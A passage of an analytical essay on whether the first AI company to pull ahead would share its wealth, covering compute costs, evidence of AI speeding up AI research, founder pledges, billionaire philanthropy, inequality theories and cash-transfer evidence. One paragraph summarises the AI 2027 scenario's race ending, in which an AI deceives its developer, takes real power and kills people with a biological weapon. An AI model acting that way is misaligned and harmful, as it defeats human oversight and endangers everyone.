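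Scarce computing power may help a first mover by keeping rivals out, and it does protect Anthropic from small newcomers. But Anthropic rents much of its computing from companies that can charge more when supply is short. Last quarter, customers wanted more than Anthropic could provide, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual rates. In its prospectus, quoted by Financial Express, Anthropic warns that it has to compete for computing with much richer companies, many of which develop their own AI models.

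Some of the rent from AI may therefore go to the suppliers. Anthropic's commitments include about $161 billion to the chip company Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX and $110 billion to Amazon. The founders' pledges don't cover these companies' profits. Sanders's bill also covers AI chips and data centres, so it would apply to some of those profits.

### Whether anyone is pulling away

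The finances mostly support the sceptics, but they are weak evidence of how fast AI research is speeding up. The best public evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

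This is what we would expect if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but there are other explanations. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the jump could be hard to repeat. Toby Ord, who wrote about widening gaps between companies, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but thinks it is possible.

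AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and OpenAI expects it to contribute more soon. It thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, similar to the one its models have produced in mathematics.

Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve on 4 December, which also falls over time. The two curves can't show which company is ahead, because each uses its own test data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, such as how to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore be behind on loss and still have the product customers prefer.

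METR has also studied Anthropic from the inside, which gives stronger evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, although Anthropic removed the detailed bottleneck analysis from the public version.

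However, companies can stay close in capability even as the industry speeds up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and it took the lead. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and it overtook OpenAI. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got the same training methods to work later. If OpenAI's lead had kept making it faster, Anthropic should have found it harder to catch up.

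Business results have been just as changeable. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's this year. OpenAI then cut its prices, released better models and grew slightly faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. So there is good evidence that AI progress is accelerating, but not yet that the acceleration favours the leading company.

Unreleased models make this harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models stronger than the ones they sell, and Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when METR includes those models. Their lead over open-weight developers could therefore be longer than four months. If a company uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, and open-weight developers match it four months after release, the company's researchers have a ten-month head start. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have much less of an advantage over each other, since both can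 use their models before releasing them.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't "close the loop", meaning that its AI systems help build their successors. If every leading company manages this at about the same time, they will all have much better AI but may still undercut each other's prices.

A stronger model also has to do work that somebody will pay for. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared popular forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that AI could reliably handle only much shorter tasks than the forecasts implied, because real work is messier than benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew more slowly between June and October than forecast. AI can still be very valuable to those companies, but a research lead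 may take longer to turn into profit than the benchmarks suggest.

### Selling the company to stay in the race

Each time an AI company sells new shares to pay for computing, its founders are entitled to a smaller part of whatever it eventually earns. The Omegas owned everything they built, while Anthropic's founders together own about 9% of a $1.5 trillion company. At the listing price, their stake is worth about $140 billion, and they have pledged 80% of it, or $112 billion. If they had owned the whole company, the same 80% pledge would have been worth $1.2 trillion.

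A founder who starts out owning all of a company and sells 10% of their remaining stake every year to pay for computing will own 90% after one year and 35% after ten. If a rival raises and spends just as much, the founder may have sold almost two-thirds of the company without getting ahead.

Financial Express reports that each of Anthropic's founders held about 3.6% of the Class A shares (the type the public can buy) before the listing and about 3.2% afterwards. Each sold only about 1.4% of their holding, so nearly all of the fall came from an increase in the number of Class A shares. More dilution is likely, because Anthropic has set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new employee plan. If it issued all of them in addition to the current 18 billion or so, the founders' combined stake would fall from about 9.4% to 8.1%, before they gave anything away.

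A donor's stake in a company can still gain value when the company sells new shares to others. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% was worth $130 billion when OpenAI was worth $500 billion. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion and another $15 billion at $1.25 trillion. If both valuations include the new money and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake has fallen to about 22% but is now worth about $275 billion.

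If OpenAI made a windfall profit of $1.2 trillion a year, losing four percentage points of the company would cost $48 billion a year, almost twice the Foundation's whole $25 billion commitment. But without the investors' money, OpenAI might not have survived long enough to earn a windfall.

By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had $131.7 billion. The money has mostly served as a reserve. Without it, suppliers would probably have been reluctant to sign such large contracts. The Omegas waited about eight hours for customers on Mechanical Turk to pay before renting more computers, whereas Anthropic usually has to book its computing 12 to 18 months in advance.

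## Whether those in control would choose to share

If a first mover ended up with a large surplus, the public would get some of it only if the owners gave it away or a government made them. The main reason to expect generosity is that it would cost such rich owners very little.

### Why generosity might be cheap

Around New Year 2026, a fear was spreading among well-off people in Silicon Valley that they had only a few years to get rich before AI made their work worthless and trapped them in a "permanent underclass". The blogger Scott Alexander responded in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He joked that even if a few AI tycoons captured everything, the worst case was owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies. Amodei had promised 10% of his wealth to people with less, and Anthropic's founders have pledged 80%.

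Soon afterwards, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander wrote that if AI made the economy 100 times larger, $25,000 of shares would grow to about $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if charity and government gave them 1% of all wealth, or 0.0001% if the economy grew a millionfold. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects even a fairly selfish society to redistribute enough.

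The 1% figure is enough only on average. Gross world product is about $120 trillion a year, so 1% of an economy 100 times larger would also be $120 trillion, or about $14,600 per person. That would be a big rise for most of the world but a steep fall for most Americans. Giving everyone the present American average, nearly $90,000 of output per person, would take about 6%, which is still a smaller share than governments redistribute today.

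*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that necessities could become unaffordable while the economy booms, because AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Alexander concedes that people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before the growth arrives. They would need help when the owners of AI had the least wealth to share.

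### Wants that have no ceiling

A tycoon can use only so many houses, but there is no limit to how much power or status a person can want. Drago and Laine (2025) point out in *The Intelligence Curse* that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point. If two tycoons want control of the same company, or more influence over the same election, the outcome depends on which of them has more money, so one who gives money away falls behind a rival who keeps investing.

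The table shows how quickly a generous owner falls behind a rival who starts with the same fortune, earns the same return and gives nothing away.

| Share of fortune given away each year | Giver's fortune as a share of the rival's after 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |

Rivalry is therefore a good reason to doubt that owners would make very large gifts, but a much weaker one to doubt the small gifts that Alexander's argument needs. An owner who gave 1% a year would hardly notice the difference for a decade. However, in a contest where a slight advantage decides the outcome, such as an arms race, even 1% might seem too much to risk.

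Over several generations, the owners who gave least would hold a growing share of the wealth, even if nobody became greedier. Today, heirs who squander their inheritance and newcomers with better ideas interrupt this process, but full automation could remove the newcomers.

### When capital no longer needs workers

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine how unequal such a world could become. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that without strong redistribution the rich keep pulling ahead, because they save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because physical capital has always needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich bought more hammers, the return on each hammer fell and the workers who could use them earned more. In developed countries,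 the owners of capital have usually received between 20% and 40% of national income.

If robots can do the work themselves, more capital no longer raises wages in this way, and the owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Ownership is already much more unequal than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Much of the poorest half's wealth is housing, which can't be used to build robots or run AI.

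Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at a level like 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also saved more and had better investments, inequality would keep growing. The essay is about people's shares of the total, not poverty, so wages might still be high.

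Charities could grow the same way. If a fully automated economy returned 30% a year, an American private foundation that spent only the required 5% of its investment assets would still grow by about a quarter.

Trammell and Patel see a steep tax on capital as essentially the only way to contain inequality. They expect such a tax to become easier to justify, as long as democracy lasts, because the economy would no longer depend on rewarding hard work. But it would be harder to collect, because higher returns would let investors shift their wealth abroad faster. At a 5% return, an investor who puts all new investment in a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax country. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. The tax would therefore have to be nearly worldwide. Poor countries would also need a share of the revenue, because they could no longer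 catch up by combining cheap labour with imported machines.

*Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, lists some of the essay's assumptions. One is that everyone respects private property indefinitely, however much of the universe one person claims. Another is that people can still make sensible investments when AI systems are far cleverer than they are. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* rejects the first assumption. It argues that states respect property today because they need people to create wealth. Once states no longer needed people for that, they could take the AI companies, whose owners have no army.

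Alexander also expects governments to step in, though more gently. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, he writes that voters who now oppose wealth taxes would quite likely change their minds when faced with immortal, unemployed plutocrats. If either reply is right, a permanent class of tycoons is less likely, but the state would control the money and would still have to choose to share it.

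### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine doubt that those who control AI-generated wealth would choose to share it. They compare AI with oil, which has often done ordinary people little good. Countries with abundant natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that depends on oil needs only enough people to get the oil to a port, so it has less to gain from a healthy, educated workforce than a government that depends on taxes from workers.

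The "intelligence curse" is the same problem with AI as the source of income. Drago and Laine think it would be worse, because AI doesn't run out and could also replace the people who staff the army and the civil service. They reject the common objection that some jobs, such as teaching, are safe because people will always want a human to do them, arguing that the state would have lost its reason to pay for schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

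Oil states vary widely, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. Each received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

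Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect this threat to stop protecting citizens once a government has AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. Such a government could crush a revolt, or stop paying for welfare once the danger had passed.

Norway is more encouraging. It had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press before it found oil, and its people have benefited greatly from the money. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with strong democracies did not. They think few countries could follow Norway's path. But the United States already holds elections, so Norway's example may be more relevant to the leading American AI companies than Equatorial Guinea's.

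Pensions are another reason for some optimism. Rich democracies pay large sums to people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote. The comparison is imperfect, since today's workers pay for pensions and expect to receive them later. If nobody worked, the payments would depend on votes alone.

Trammell and Patel think votes could keep their force because people don't have to be useful to have power. People may also have power because they could do great damage, for example with engineered viruses, though a society would have to find a less destructive way to turn this into political influence. One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* objects in a comment below the essay that a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state run by machines. Such a state might also treat a large, dangerous population as a reason to have fewer people. This objection seems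 right, and it makes existing elections and laws much safer to rely on than the threat of violence.

### Losing influence without anyone deciding to

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose out even if no owner or ruler meant them to. Today's economy mostly serves people because people do much of the work and the buying. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States also depend on taxpayers, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders.

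As AI takes over each of these roles, people lose a way of making companies and governments serve them. A company that kept its human managers, or gave away money its rivals were investing, might lose customers to those rivals. A country that kept slow human oversight of its army might fall behind its enemies. Each loss of influence also makes the next more likely, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits lobbying for laws that let them replace more.

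Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people live well on dividends or a basic income but have less and less say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In the severe one, they cannot afford food or land. A generous fund could prevent the severe outcome without preventing the mild one, because people who live on its payments would still have lost the bargaining power they had as workers.

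The process may not run to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. In a democracy, the first people to lose out would still have votes and could demand a halt. People may also keep paying each other for things they prefer a person to do. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, describes such a human economy alongside a machine one. A customer pays a human barista, who spends part of the money on machine-made goods. The machines never buy coffee from the barista, so money leaves the human economy unless people also receive income from shares or the state.

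Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They argue well that the pressures exist, but they give less reason to think that voters and governments would fail at every stage to resist them.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI far more capable than any person. It is meant as a forecast, not a recommendation. The story has two endings, and ordinary people receive a generous income in both.

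In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues despite signs that its AI is deceiving it. By 2029 people have little useful work left and live on an "incredibly luxurious universal basic income". Politicians and managers still appear to be in charge, but the AI has all the real power. In 2030 it kills people with a biological weapon because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to an AI whose reasoning people can read, and the government merges the leading American projects. An Oversight Committee of 10 to 20 people takes control. About half are technology executives and the rest are government officials, including the president. Members can all read each other's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against the others.

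This committee shares a great deal of wealth. By 2029 basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty, even in developing countries. Inequality also soars, because people who held the right AI stocks become billionaires or trillionaires. They compete for the few things that remain scarce, such as Manhattan penthouses. Even the richest of them have less power than the committee.

*AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power. Some members might want to restore democracy and warn Congress or the press about colleagues who didn't. Control could then pass to Congress, where more members would be likely to care about outsiders. Other members might try to keep power out of ambition, or because they feared that an honest investigation would expose something they had done. With the AI's advice, they could probably find a safe way to do so. The public's best protection in this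 story is disagreement among the committee's members, since a single owner would have no colleagues to expose a plot.

In 2026 the same team published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that it does recommend. In it, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spend the extra time making AI safe and spreading its power widely. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that the plan includes a citizen's dividend of $1 million per person by 2035. Paying every American that much would cost about $340 trillion, nearly three times today's gross world product, so the dividend depends on extraordinary growth even with the delay.

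### What very rich people have given so far

The behaviour of today's billionaires is the best available evidence of whether those who control AI-generated wealth would share it. In 2010 some of the richest Americans launched the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 people have signed the pledge, which is not legally binding.

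The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, examined whether signers had kept their pledge in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). It found that only one living couple among the original American signers, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half of their wealth. Of 22 signers who had died, eight had kept the promise. Living signers still have time, but many have been getting richer faster than they give. The original signers who were still billionaires had more than doubled their wealth since 2010, after inflation.

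Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has not signed. International Business Times' *Jeff Bezos Gave Away $629 Million in Amazon Stock in 2026* (2026) puts this year's gifts at less than 0.2% of his $376.7 billion fortune. The same share of a household's $200,000 would be about $330. In 2020 he promised $10 billion for climate and nature by 2030, and by this autumn his Earth Fund had granted about $2.4 billion. The fund would have to give away $1.9 billion a year to grant the rest on time.

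Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. His foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, down from $474 million in 2024, according to JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), an Indonesian report on the foundation's tax filing. The 2025 total is about 0.05% of the $812 billion he was worth in November 2026. More than $310 million of that total went to another nonprofit he founded, which runs schools in Texas, so less than $90 million went elsewhere. The foundation has about $16 billion, and he reports working on it for about an hour a week.

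Musk has said, reasonably, that it is easy to give money for the appearance of doing good and very hard to do real good with it, but this doesn't explain why others give so much more. MacKenzie Scott, Bezos's former wife, signed the pledge in 2019 and gave away more than $7 billion in 2025 alone. That is 11 times what Bezos gave in 2026, and it came from a smaller fortune that was also made from Amazon.

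These figures fit only loosely with Alexander's argument, which requires between 0.0001% and 1% of wealth to reach everyone else through charity and government combined. Bezos and Musk both gave a share within that range, but they fell well short of the 1% needed if the economy grows a hundredfold, the less extreme of Alexander's two cases. Musk's giving also didn't keep up with his wealth. Between 2021 and 2024 he gave about $1.4 billion, while his fortune grew by hundreds of billions.

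Past donors are a limited guide to the people who may get rich from AI. Many of those at Anthropic promised to give money away before they had much of it, and some employees have already made gifts they cannot take back. AI might also make giving easier by finding and checking good projects, which would remove the difficulty Musk describes. But owners in a close AI race would have a stronger reason to keep their shares than most of today's billionaires do, because they could lose influence over the technology by selling.

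The difference between Bezos and Scott may be the most useful part of the record. With hundreds of donors, a few very generous ones can make up for the rest. If a single first mover held most of the surplus, sharing would depend on whether that person or group was more like Scott or more like Bezos, and nobody could know that in advance. Shares already given away are therefore much better evidence than a pledge, however sincere. By that test, the OpenAI Foundation's holding is strong evidence, though the foundation has paid out little so far.

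### Who gets to decide

Even if the owners gave generously, a few people would be choosing for everyone else. Whether they should have that much say is a separate question from whether they would give. Tegmark's Omegas and the committee in *AI 2027* both give enormous amounts, but the recipients can't vote them out in either story.

In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich sets out both sides of the second question. He objects that a large foundation turns private wealth into public power. Voters can't remove a donor who reshapes schools badly, as they could a mayor who neglected them. Taxpayers also bear part of the cost. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given, the government has 35 cents less to spend on things that voters chose. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) adds that wealth and political influence are already extremely unequal, and expects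 this to make the harm from AI worse.

Reich still thinks foundations can be worth having. Governments tend to pay for what most voters want, and politicians who face an election in two years have little reason to start an experiment that takes 20. A foundation can support a minority's interests, or try something risky that a government can adopt if it works. In the 1950s the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for much of the research behind the contraceptive pill, which the US government would not fund. Donors can also help foreigners, who have no vote in the donor's country and would get nothing from most of the public-ownership plans in the United States.

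This defence works best when there are many donors and none is very large. If one foundation makes a mistake, others can try something different, and a government can still outspend them all. A first mover with more money than most governments would have no such check on its mistakes. Scientists, charities and newspapers that depended on it would find it hard to say it was wrong. The case for letting the owners choose the causes therefore gets weaker as AI makes them richer.

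The owners could answer part of the objection by giving away control along with the money. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares ways to do this. If a state fund owns the shares, citizens have influence only through the government that manages it. Citizens who own shares directly can vote as shareholders and still collect dividends when a company moves abroad. However, millions of small shareholders might not use their votes well, and a well-run state fund could have more influence over the companies. Either arrangement would give the public a claim that did not depend on the donor's continued goodwill. But owners who are willing to give away money may still want to keep control. Anthropic's founders, for example, have arranged to keep their votes after giving away most of their shares.

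## What the money could buy in science and welfare

A first mover that wanted to share its wealth could give people cash, pay for research and services such as clinics, or give away something useful that its AI produces. The cost of giving cash is the easiest to estimate.

### Doubling the incomes of the poorer half

In Tegmark's story, the poorer half of the world earns about 4% of global income. The World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* puts the share at 8% in 2025, up from 6% in 1980. The poorer half includes 2.8 billion adults, who earn an average of about $5,100 a year. Doubling their incomes would cost about $14 trillion a year.

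That overstates the cost at market exchange rates. The figures imply a world income of about $178 trillion, well above gross world product of roughly $120 trillion, so they appear to be adjusted for lower prices in poor countries. Without that adjustment, the poorer half's share would be below 8%, and doubling its income would cost less than $9.6 trillion a year. At Tegmark's 4%, it would cost $4.8 trillion. His figure may be about right at market exchange rates, but those rates understate what poor people's incomes can buy.

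The OpenAI Foundation's shares and the Anthropic shares promised to charity are worth roughly $540 billion at recent prices. If charities could sell them all at those prices, the money would double the incomes of the poorer half of the world's adults, 2.8 billion people, for three to six weeks. If charities instead invested the money and paid out 5% a year, each of those adults would get about $10 a year.

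The $2.2 trillion a year that the Windfall Clause could raise from a company with $12 trillion in profit would go further, increasing those incomes by a quarter to a half. The Omegas could earn a lot of gratitude by spending less, but doubling those incomes would take 4% to 8% of world output.

### Ending extreme poverty

Nearly ending extreme poverty would cost much less. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that cash payments could cut the global rate to 1% for $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world output. It defines extreme poverty as living on less than $2.15 a day, in 2017 dollars adjusted for local prices. The estimate is based on household surveys from 34 countries, where 76% of the world's poorest people live.

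If officials knew exactly how poor each household was, they could top everyone up to the poverty line for about 0.08% of world output. But surveys typically reach at most one person in 10,000, so officials have to guess from things they can check, such as what a house is made of. Some of the money goes to people who are already above the line, and some households need a larger payment than officials would estimate from their houses. In the 34 countries, these errors make the programme four times as expensive as it would be with perfect information. It still costs 19% as much as paying everyone a basic income equal to the poverty line.

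The $540 billion would cover the annual cost of $304 billion for less than two years. A fund that paid out 5% a year would need about $6 trillion to cover that cost indefinitely, more than twice investors' combined valuation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Using the World Bank's newer poverty line of $3 a day would raise the cost by 64%. Governments could afford the cost under either poverty line, but the AI donors could not.

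Helping workers who lost their jobs to AI, as Anthropic's fund might, would raise a different problem in finding the right people. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that identifying these workers may be harder than paying them. Graduates whom nobody hired may never learn whether AI was the reason, whereas a closed factory is easy to find.

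### What happens when people get cash

Some of the best evidence comes from Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in a randomised trial across 653 villages. The payment was about 75% of a household's annual income, according to the University of Oxford's *Study Finds Giving Pregnant Women Cash Transfers Cuts Infant Mortality in Half*. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected data on more than 100,000 births and found in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* that the cash reduced deaths before age one by 48% and deaths before age five by 45%.

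Women who received the money worked much less around the time of the birth, ate better, and were more likely to deliver in a hospital. The effect faded quickly if the cash came more than three months from the birth. A donor who mainly wanted to save infants could therefore save far more with the same money by making the payments close to the birth.

Gains in income can last for years but are less predictable. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes a Ugandan programme that gave young people about $375 each. Recipients earned more than non-recipients for up to four years, but by the ninth year non-recipients had mostly caught up. Twelve years on, during the pandemic, male recipients were earning 22% more than male non-recipients. GiveDirectly also reports early, unpublished results from Kenya, where recipients were spending about 12% more than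 similar households up to seven years later.

Little evidence suggests that people stop working when they receive cash. *End of extreme poverty* (Kharas, Faye and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 72 cash programmes that found no such effect on average. *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* reports that a monthly basic income in another Kenyan experiment led people to switch to self-employment without working less. A single $500 payment did more for new businesses and incomes than $22 a month for two years.

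If AI donors paid whole regions at once, prices might rise and cancel out some of the benefit. GiveDirectly tried this in Khongoni, Malawi, giving every adult $550, enough to double the local economy. According to GiveDirectly's *Can cash accelerate the end of extreme poverty?* (2025), prices rose only about 1% more than in surrounding areas, and the difference disappeared after five months. The share of adults living on more than $3 a day rose from 36% to 65% in a year, or to 79% with an allowance for things like new roofs and mattresses. These income figures come from the charity's own before-and-after surveys, so other changes may explain part of the rise.

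People in Khongoni could also shop in the nearby capital if local traders raised their prices. A whole country would have to import more, which could affect its exchange rate, and nobody has tested that. A randomised trial under way in another part of Malawi covers 185,000 people, with payments averaging $670 per adult, according to the Center for Global Development. Kharas and colleagues propose a national trial at $1 billion a year for five years. One of the proposal's leaders co-founded GiveDirectly, but the trial is still a good idea because it would cost about 1% of the AI donors' $540 billion and show whether much larger sums would work.

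### Between the pledge and the clinic

Several years can pass between a donor's promise and a patient's treatment. Many AI employees have put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose recipients later. *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026) reports that Americans hold more than $300 billion in these accounts and pay out about a quarter of it a year. A substantial part of these payouts just goes to other donor-advised funds.

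A payout of a quarter is still well above the 5% minimum for private foundations, so the average account is not idle. The problem is the accounts that have sat untouched for years, which the law allows because it sets no minimum for them. Providers usually earn fees on the money they hold, so they have little reason to hurry donors. Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly and David Goldberg runs Founders Pledge, which advises donors, so both would benefit if the money moved faster.

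Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that people and institutions connected with OpenAI and Anthropic have $370 billion for philanthropy and will give about $50 billion a year. That would be nearly 14% of the total. Bridgespan (2026) finds that American households with at least $500 million give 1.2% of their assets a year, and at that rate the $370 billion would produce only $4.4 billion a year. Allardice (2026), in *The Absorption Problem*, doubts that these donors will give $50 billion a year but expects them to give at a higher rate than usual. On a podcast from the software company Dimagi, he advised newly rich donors to give away 10% in their first year.

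Even a donor who wants to spend quickly may struggle to find enough good projects. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, spends $100 million to $150 million a year. It thinks its global funding gap is in the hundreds of millions, not billions, because nets are useful only in certain places and seasons. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, made $418 million in grants in 2025. It expects to approach or exceed $1 billion this year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

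Good projects can also get worse as they grow. Allardice describes a Kenyan programme that hired teachers on short contracts. Pupils' test scores rose when a charity ran it, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero when the government ran it in a nationwide experiment. The Center for Global Development is more optimistic about charities that already spend $1 billion or more a year, because donors could pay them to expand their best programmes without building anything new. It acknowledges that it may be biased because of its close work with these charities.

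GiveDirectly is preparing to handle $5 billion a year by 2028, having delivered a little over $1 billion in total since it began. Starting work in a new country takes one to two years because it requires government approval, a payment system and a trusted local director. GiveDirectly also needs far better ways to catch fraud. KSL reports that GiveDirectly has raised money to supply many more of the $15 phones on which people receive their payments.

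GiveDirectly has learned to be careful about how fast it grows. When it increased its payments from $40 million to about $250 million in 2020, Allardice writes, staff burned out and the charity took risks he would not take again. In Uganda, it had neglected its relations with the government, and officials shut it down after a rumour that it was buying votes. It needed two years to recover. Even if it delivered $5 billion a year, GiveDirectly would provide less than 2% of the cost of ending extreme poverty.

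### Which parts of research would speed up

Better AI would shorten some of the delays in research. Amodei made the optimistic case in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He thought millions of copies of an AI cleverer than Nobel prizewinners, working together as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. But he also listed limits that intelligence alone cannot overcome, such as how fast cells grow, data that nobody has collected yet, and laws that restrict experiments.

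Suppose a drug takes four years of design and laboratory work, then seven years of human trials and approval. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the total would fall from 11 years to 7.4. For the whole process to be ten times faster, the trials and approval would have to take about eight months.

Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If 10% of patients normally die and a drug cuts that to 9%, a typical trial needs about 27,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If it cuts deaths to 5%, about 900 people are enough. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious, and he pointed out that the first Covid vaccines were approved in about nine months.

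This argument is strong on the size of trials but weaker on their length. If the deaths happen over five years, the trial with 900 people still lasts five years. Researchers can sometimes rely on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, but they first need evidence that it predicts survival.

Money helps mainly by paying for many trials at once. Ten simultaneous trials finish no sooner than one, but they test ten times as many ideas. Since Amodei's prediction is about how much medicine achieves in a decade, it could come close to being right even if each drug still took years. That would require plenty of patients and hospitals as well as ideas.

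The cash experiments show why some waiting is hard to avoid. Walker and colleagues could not count deaths before age five until enough time had passed for children to reach that age. The Ugandan grants looked like a lasting success after four years but a failure after nine. AI could have analysed each survey in an afternoon, but the researchers would still have had to wait for the next one.

In poor countries, the treatments people need may already exist but not reach them. Childhood vaccines work very well, but Allardice says a shortage of refrigerated transport, clinics and health workers limits their use. AI might design a vaccine that doesn't need refrigeration, but health workers would still have to give the injections.

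### Mathematics as a gift

Mathematics avoids most of these delays because a proof is finished once somebody has checked it, and a computer can often do the checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

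The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with code that let a computer check the proof. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

OpenAI gave the results away as a public good, without a charity or a grant, while it was still making heavy losses. A company well ahead in AI can therefore give the public something valuable long before it has money to spare.

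But OpenAI kept the model, so mathematicians received answers without the means to get more, and the company decided which problems to try. About 400 of the manuscripts came without checkable code, and experts will need a lot of time to read them. A company could give away software, lessons or drug designs in the same way. Software would be useful almost immediately, but a drug design would still need years of trials.

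### Causes that many people value a little

Ending poverty abroad is what Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls a moral public good. Many people want it for moral reasons, even if they gain nothing themselves, but few care enough to pay for it alone.

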